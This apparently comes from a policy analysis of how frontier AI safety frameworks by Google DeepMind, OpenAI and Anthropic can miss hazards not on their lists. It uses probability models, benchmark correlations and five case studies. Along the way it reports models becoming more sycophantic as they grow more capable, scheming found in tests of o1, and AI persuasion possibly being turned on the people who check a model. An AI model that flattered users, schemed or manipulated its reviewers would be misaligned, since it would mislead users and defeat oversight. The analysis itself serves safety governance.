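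Google DeepMind's April 2026 framework could allow the company to accept a model with a dangerous capability outside its listed hazards. In a full assessment, the company relies mainly on "early warning evaluations", which cover threats it has already identified. It accepts the risk of any model that reaches none of its listed levels, reasoning that such a model "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute much to a significant or severe risk. This is true only if the list is complete. The company also expects to look at broad skills such as tool use, reasoning and scientific understanding, so its testers may well notice an unusual change. But these skills have no levels of their own, and the rule for accepting a model depends on levels.

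OpenAI's April 2025 framework has a similar gap. An update with an unexpectedly large gain in capability must go through automated tests, but OpenAI designed these tests for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack and AI self-improvement. If the scores stay below preset limits, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can recommend taking no further action. The group can also order a deeper investigation, but mainly to check the automated results for the same three categories. An update that had become unexpectedly good at manipulating people could therefore trigger the tests but get no further review because it scored low in those categories.

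Anthropic's March 2025 policy went further by requiring Anthropic, in a full assessment, to make a compelling case that no threat model it had left out carried a substantial amount of risk. A threat model is an account of who might cause harm, how, and what they would need from the AI.

The scope of the duty is unclear. Anthropic placed it under the words "for each capability threshold", so on a strict reading staff only had to look for neglected routes to the listed dangers, such as an unusual way of making a weapon. On a broader reading, they had to consider any serious danger, including persuasion, which Anthropic recognised as a risk but left out of the policy's commitments as too poorly understood. They would then have had to explain in every full assessment why persuasion didn't carry substantial risk.

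The duty is missing from the July 2026 policy. Anthropic now promises that its Risk Reports will state its criteria for choosing which catastrophic risks to assess. The reports must cover at least the four dangers in the policy's main table: known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, new kinds of these weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Anthropic's list of changes doesn't mention the removal. It probably happened in the complete rewrite of February 2026, because the entries for the other versions since March 2025 describe unrelated changes.

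Publishing the criteria lets outsiders see why Anthropic left a risk out and argue with the decision. But a company can follow its criteria faithfully and still overlook something important. That would have counted as a failure under the old duty, but it might not under the new rule.

Independent reviewers could point out such an omission, because Anthropic wants them to comment publicly on its reasoning. However, Anthropic has to arrange a full external review only if a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also request a review. When Anthropic stopped relying on a fixed set of tests in October 2024, it warned that predefined tests "may miss emerging risks", and that argument for looking more widely still applies.

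### A chain of four links

A general trigger catches an unlisted ability only if four things happen. The trigger fires, the tests look in the right place, the testers bring out the ability, and someone with enough authority acts on the result. If p₁ to p₄ are the chances of each step, given that the earlier ones have succeeded, the chance of the whole chain is

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄

Nobody has measured these chances, but suppose they are 90%, 40%, 70% and 80%. The developer would then catch the ability about 20% of the time, even though three of the four steps usually work. The table shows how that figure changes if the developer improves only one step.

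| Link | Starting chance | Overall chance if this link is 10 points better | Overall chance if this link is perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trigger fires | 90% | 22% | 22% |
| The tests look in the right place | 40% | 25% | 50% |
| Elicitation succeeds | 70% | 23% | 29% |
| Someone acts | 80% | 23% | 25% |

A perfect trigger would add only two percentage points, while a perfect choice of tests would add thirty. With these numbers, a developer that lowers its compute interval from 4x to 3x is working on the part of the process with the least room for improvement. The comparison leaves out cost, and perfect coverage of unknown dangers is impossible. But even raising coverage from 40% to 50% would help more than a perfect trigger.

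Testing more often doesn't solve the problem either. If every round of testing had a fresh 20% chance of success, five rounds would catch the ability 68% of the time. In practice, a developer usually repeats much the same tests, so an ability that they don't cover in January will probably escape them in July as well. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the tests cover the ability at all, and the other three links succeed or fail independently in each round. After n rounds, the chance of catching it is

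0.4 × (1 − 0.496ⁿ)

where 0.496 is the chance that at least one of the other links fails. This gives 20% after one round, 30% after two and 39% after five. It never exceeds 40%, however often the developer tests.

The 40% figure may also be too high. If staff run only the tests for listed hazards, they might notice an unrelated danger by accident 5% of the time. The chance of the whole chain working would then be 2.5%.

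### Does general ability predict particular dangers?

The 90% chance that the trigger fires depends on another assumption, which is that dangerous abilities tend to arrive together with general improvements. Some evidence comes from Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, who wanted to know whether safety benchmarks measure anything other than general capability. Their method has three steps:

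1. Collect models' scores on 12 general benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense.
2. Find the weighted combination of these scores on which the models differ most, and use it as each model's capability score. For 26 chat models, it accounted for about 71% of the variation.
3. Rank the models by capability and by their results on a safety benchmark, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings.

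Ren and colleagues scored every safety benchmark so that a higher number meant a safer model. A negative correlation with capability therefore means that more capable models tended to behave worse. The table shows some of their results for chat models.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with general capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
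| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats different groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoids stereotypes | 28.5% |
| MACHIAVELLI (power score) | Avoids seeking power in text-based games | −46.1% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't simply repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

The general benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and Ren and colleagues considered anything below 40% low. Sycophancy was about as strongly correlated with general capability as these benchmarks were with one another, but more capable models were more sycophantic.

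For a trigger, the strength of the correlation matters more than its sign. If a harmful tendency reliably grows as models improve, a rule based on general capability will often fire at about the right time. If the two measures follow a joint bell curve with correlation r, a model in the more sycophantic half has a chance of

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

of also being in the more capable half, where r is the size of the correlation and the arcsine is in radians. For sycophancy, this is about 73%. For a trait with a correlation of 33%, it is about 61%, and with no correlation it is 50%, the same as tossing a coin. General capability is therefore a useful clue to some traits and almost no help with others.

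These figures probably overstate how well a trigger would work at a leading company. The models in the study ranged from one with half a billion parameters to some of the strongest open models of early 2024, and correlations tend to be weaker among similar models. The study also compared different models, while a trigger usually compares versions of the same model. A tendency to flatter users is also very different from the ability to plan an attack.

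Ren and colleagues also found it hard to predict which benchmarks would be closely related to general capability. Arguments that seemed reasonable beforehand often turned out wrong. A developer therefore can't safely assume that an ability it has never measured will rise with its overall scores.

Later evidence is mixed. Ho and colleagues' general scores closely tracked METR's time horizons, but in 2026 cyber skills were months ahead of their trend while Epoch AI's general index stayed close to its own. General capability may be a good guide to whether a model can finish long software tasks but a poor one to whether it has advanced unusually fast in one specialised skill.

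### How frameworks score on finding unknown risks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examines what companies promise to do about dangers they haven't identified. The study, conducted for SaferAI, scores twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups, covering how companies identify, analyse, treat and govern risks.

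Each score is one of seven values from 0% to 100%. A company gets 0% if its framework doesn't mention the subject, 10% if it barely acknowledges it, and 50% if it has a structured approach with important gaps. Vague wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than a firm promise. Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two others checked the results for consistency.

Anthropic had the highest overall score at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored between 0% and 10% on finding unknown kinds of risk. Amazon and the Emirati company G42 suggested that red-teaming might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA mentioned testing for "emerging risks", but none of the twelve companies committed to a process for finding them.

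Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company adopting the best existing practice on every criterion would score 51%, almost three times the median. Most companies could therefore improve a great deal by copying their competitors. For unknown risks, though, they had no good example to copy, because no company scored above 10%.

Anthropic scored low even though its policy at the time still required it to consider threats it wasn't testing for. The study used version 2.2, from May 2025, which lists no change to that duty. One possible explanation is that the policy required staff to argue that nothing was missing but didn't specify how to look. They could meet that duty by reviewing published research and concluding that they had covered the main dangers, without exploring the model itself.

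The scores reflect what companies wrote in their frameworks, which may differ from what they do. Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming in 2022, but Stelling and colleagues gave no credit for it because they couldn't tell whether the company still did it. They also left out system cards and Anthropic's separate document on legal compliance. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third overall but scored no better than the others on unknown risks. A score of 10% does not mean a 10% chance of finding a new danger. The study mainly shows that outsiders can't rely on these frameworks to make a company search for new dangers, even if its staff choose to do so.

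### Five dangers outside the lists

Five cases give a rough idea of where the process of catching unlisted hazards fails. Each involves a danger that a company, at some point, either left off its list or said it would watch without setting a capability threshold.

| Danger and company | Did a general trigger fire? | Did the required tests cover it? | Did anyone bring it out? | Did anyone act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
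| Manipulation, Google DeepMind | No public evidence | Not before September 2025 | Unknown | The company added it to the list |
| Persuasion, OpenAI | Probably, with each new frontier model | Not after April 2025 | Outside researchers did in 2026 | OpenAI handles it outside the framework |
| Cyberattack, Anthropic | Probably, with Claude Mythos Preview | Yes, without a threshold | Yes, although some tests were too easy | Anthropic restricted access |
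| Sycophancy, OpenAI | Probably not, for an update to GPT-4o | No | Users did after release | OpenAI withdrew the update |
| Scheming, OpenAI | Unclear | Not in the 2023 framework | Yes, in tests of o1 | OpenAI added related research categories |

In four of the five cases, the required tests didn't cover the danger for some period. For persuasion, that gap began when OpenAI removed the category from its framework. This fits the view that choosing the tests is the step most likely to fail, but five hand-picked cases can't show how often each step fails. They also leave out dangers that nobody has noticed yet, which matter most here.

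Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework's list of hazards, which shows that a company can fix a gap in its list without waiting for a trigger or a disaster. The framework now has a critical level for models whose skill at manipulation could lead to large-scale harm. In April 2026, the company also introduced lower levels for significant but less severe risks in weapons, AI research and misalignment, but not in manipulation. A model could therefore become much more manipulative before it reached any level on the list.

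OpenAI, by contrast, stopped tracking persuasion. Its framework covers only harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and OpenAI decided that persuasion didn't fit. It argued that many of the problems with persuasion needed solutions across society. It continued to study persuasion, investigate influence operations and ban the use of its products for political campaigning.

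Fourteen months later, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provided new evidence of how persuasive models had become. It compared models from several companies with human persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again.

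The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and spent about eight hours preparing. After the debaters had practised against the AI and studied its methods, the gap was still 4.1 points. In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, talking to professional fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and talking to the AI raised it by about 21 pence.

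The AI's advantage seems to have come from speed and volume. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at a human pace and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. These limits also cut the number of factual claims in each conversation from about 37 to 12. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

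This kind of danger is hard to catch with a trigger based on improvement. Chatbots have been able to write quickly and at length for years, so there may have been no sudden gain to detect. A new model could show little change from the last one even if both were more persuasive than almost any person. A developer would have to compare its models with people to notice this.

The study doesn't prove that OpenAI was wrong to drop persuasion, because the effects it found don't amount to a harm on the scale that OpenAI requires. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The participants had also agreed to take part in a paid study and spend several minutes in conversation, which many voters wouldn't do.

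But persuasion could also make other dangers worse. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a misaligned system might use it on the people who check its behaviour. OpenAI partly recognises this link by including social engineering (tricking people into giving access or information) in its research on long-range autonomy. A developer could reasonably decide that persuasion isn't a severe hazard in itself and still test for it before relying on human reviewers.

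Anthropic's approach to cyberattacks had a better outcome. In 2025, Anthropic couldn't say what level of cyber ability would call for stronger safeguards, so it listed cyberattacks separately for continuing assessment. It promised to consult experts, test models before or after release, and record any important results. The July 2026 policy still has no cyber threshold, but the restricted release of Mythos Preview shows that a developer can catch a danger without one if someone tests for it and is free to act. But Anthropic's decision was voluntary, and if it had chosen differently, outsiders would have had no published limit to cite.

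Sycophancy was already known, although it wasn't a listed hazard. Ren and colleagues published results on it in 2024, so a benchmark existed well before OpenAI released the GPT-4o update without testing for it. Scheming, in which a model secretly works towards aims its developers didn't intend, is a similar case. Pistillo, who works at the testing organisation Apollo Research, cites tests of o1 by Apollo and OpenAI as evidence that new models had dangerous abilities outside OpenAI's 2023 framework. The research categories OpenAI created in April 2025 cover some of this behaviour.

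Researchers already knew about each of the five dangers while the company concerned had no required test or no threshold for it. An unlisted hazard is often one that a company has left out but others already know how to measure. Developers can partly fix this by testing for the hazards on their competitors' lists, which takes much less imagination than searching for new ones. They still need exploratory testing for dangers that nobody has thought of.

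### What general triggers are still good for

Supporters of general triggers can accept all this and still want to keep them. Multiplying the probabilities makes a perfect trigger look unimportant, but it also shows how much a bad one lowers the chance of catching an ability, since even excellent testers can't find anything in a model that nobody has asked them to examine. If the trigger in the earlier example fired only 30% of the time, the chance of catching the ability would fall from 20% to about 7%.

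General triggers also take few resources to use, and they don't require anyone to predict the next danger. A developer can decide when to re-examine a model without knowing what to look for, although testers will need some idea of that.

Regular testing also limits how long a change goes unexamined. Suppose a dangerous ability appears at a random point in a six-month testing interval. The next assessment comes three months later on average. If the tests cover the ability, and each assessment has a 56% chance of bringing it out and leading to action, the average wait is

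3 + 6 × (0.44 / 0.56) ≈ 7.7 months

This is slow, but better than waiting for an incident. The estimate assumes that each assessment is an independent attempt. If testers keep making the same mistake, the wait will be longer, and if the tests don't cover the ability at all, the wait has no limit.

The strongest reason for concern is that when a company announces that a model has passed a full assessment, readers may be falsely reassured about dangers that nobody tested for. Suppose 10% of major updates bring a serious unlisted ability, and a full assessment has a 40% chance of testing in the right place and a 70% chance of finding the ability if it does, or 28% overall. If the testers find nothing, the chance that the model has such an ability falls only from 10% to 7.4%. For an equally common listed danger, where testers are certain to look in the right place, a clean result lowers the chance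 to 3.2%.

A developer could reduce this problem by setting aside part of each full assessment for tests outside its own list. In a four-week assessment, testers might spend one week on hazards from competitors' lists and on open-ended exploration. But if that week were taken from testing the listed hazards, the developer might miss a dangerous improvement in biological weapons while looking for something less serious. Companies chose most of their listed hazards because the possible harm was extreme. Making the assessment longer would therefore be safer, though it would delay releases somewhat.

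The extra week would achieve little if the rules for accepting a model stayed the same. Under a strict reading of Google DeepMind's rule, a model that reaches no listed level is acceptable even if testers have just found a worrying ability that isn't on the list. The company would also have to make acceptance depend on a review of such findings, like the named-officer process described earlier.
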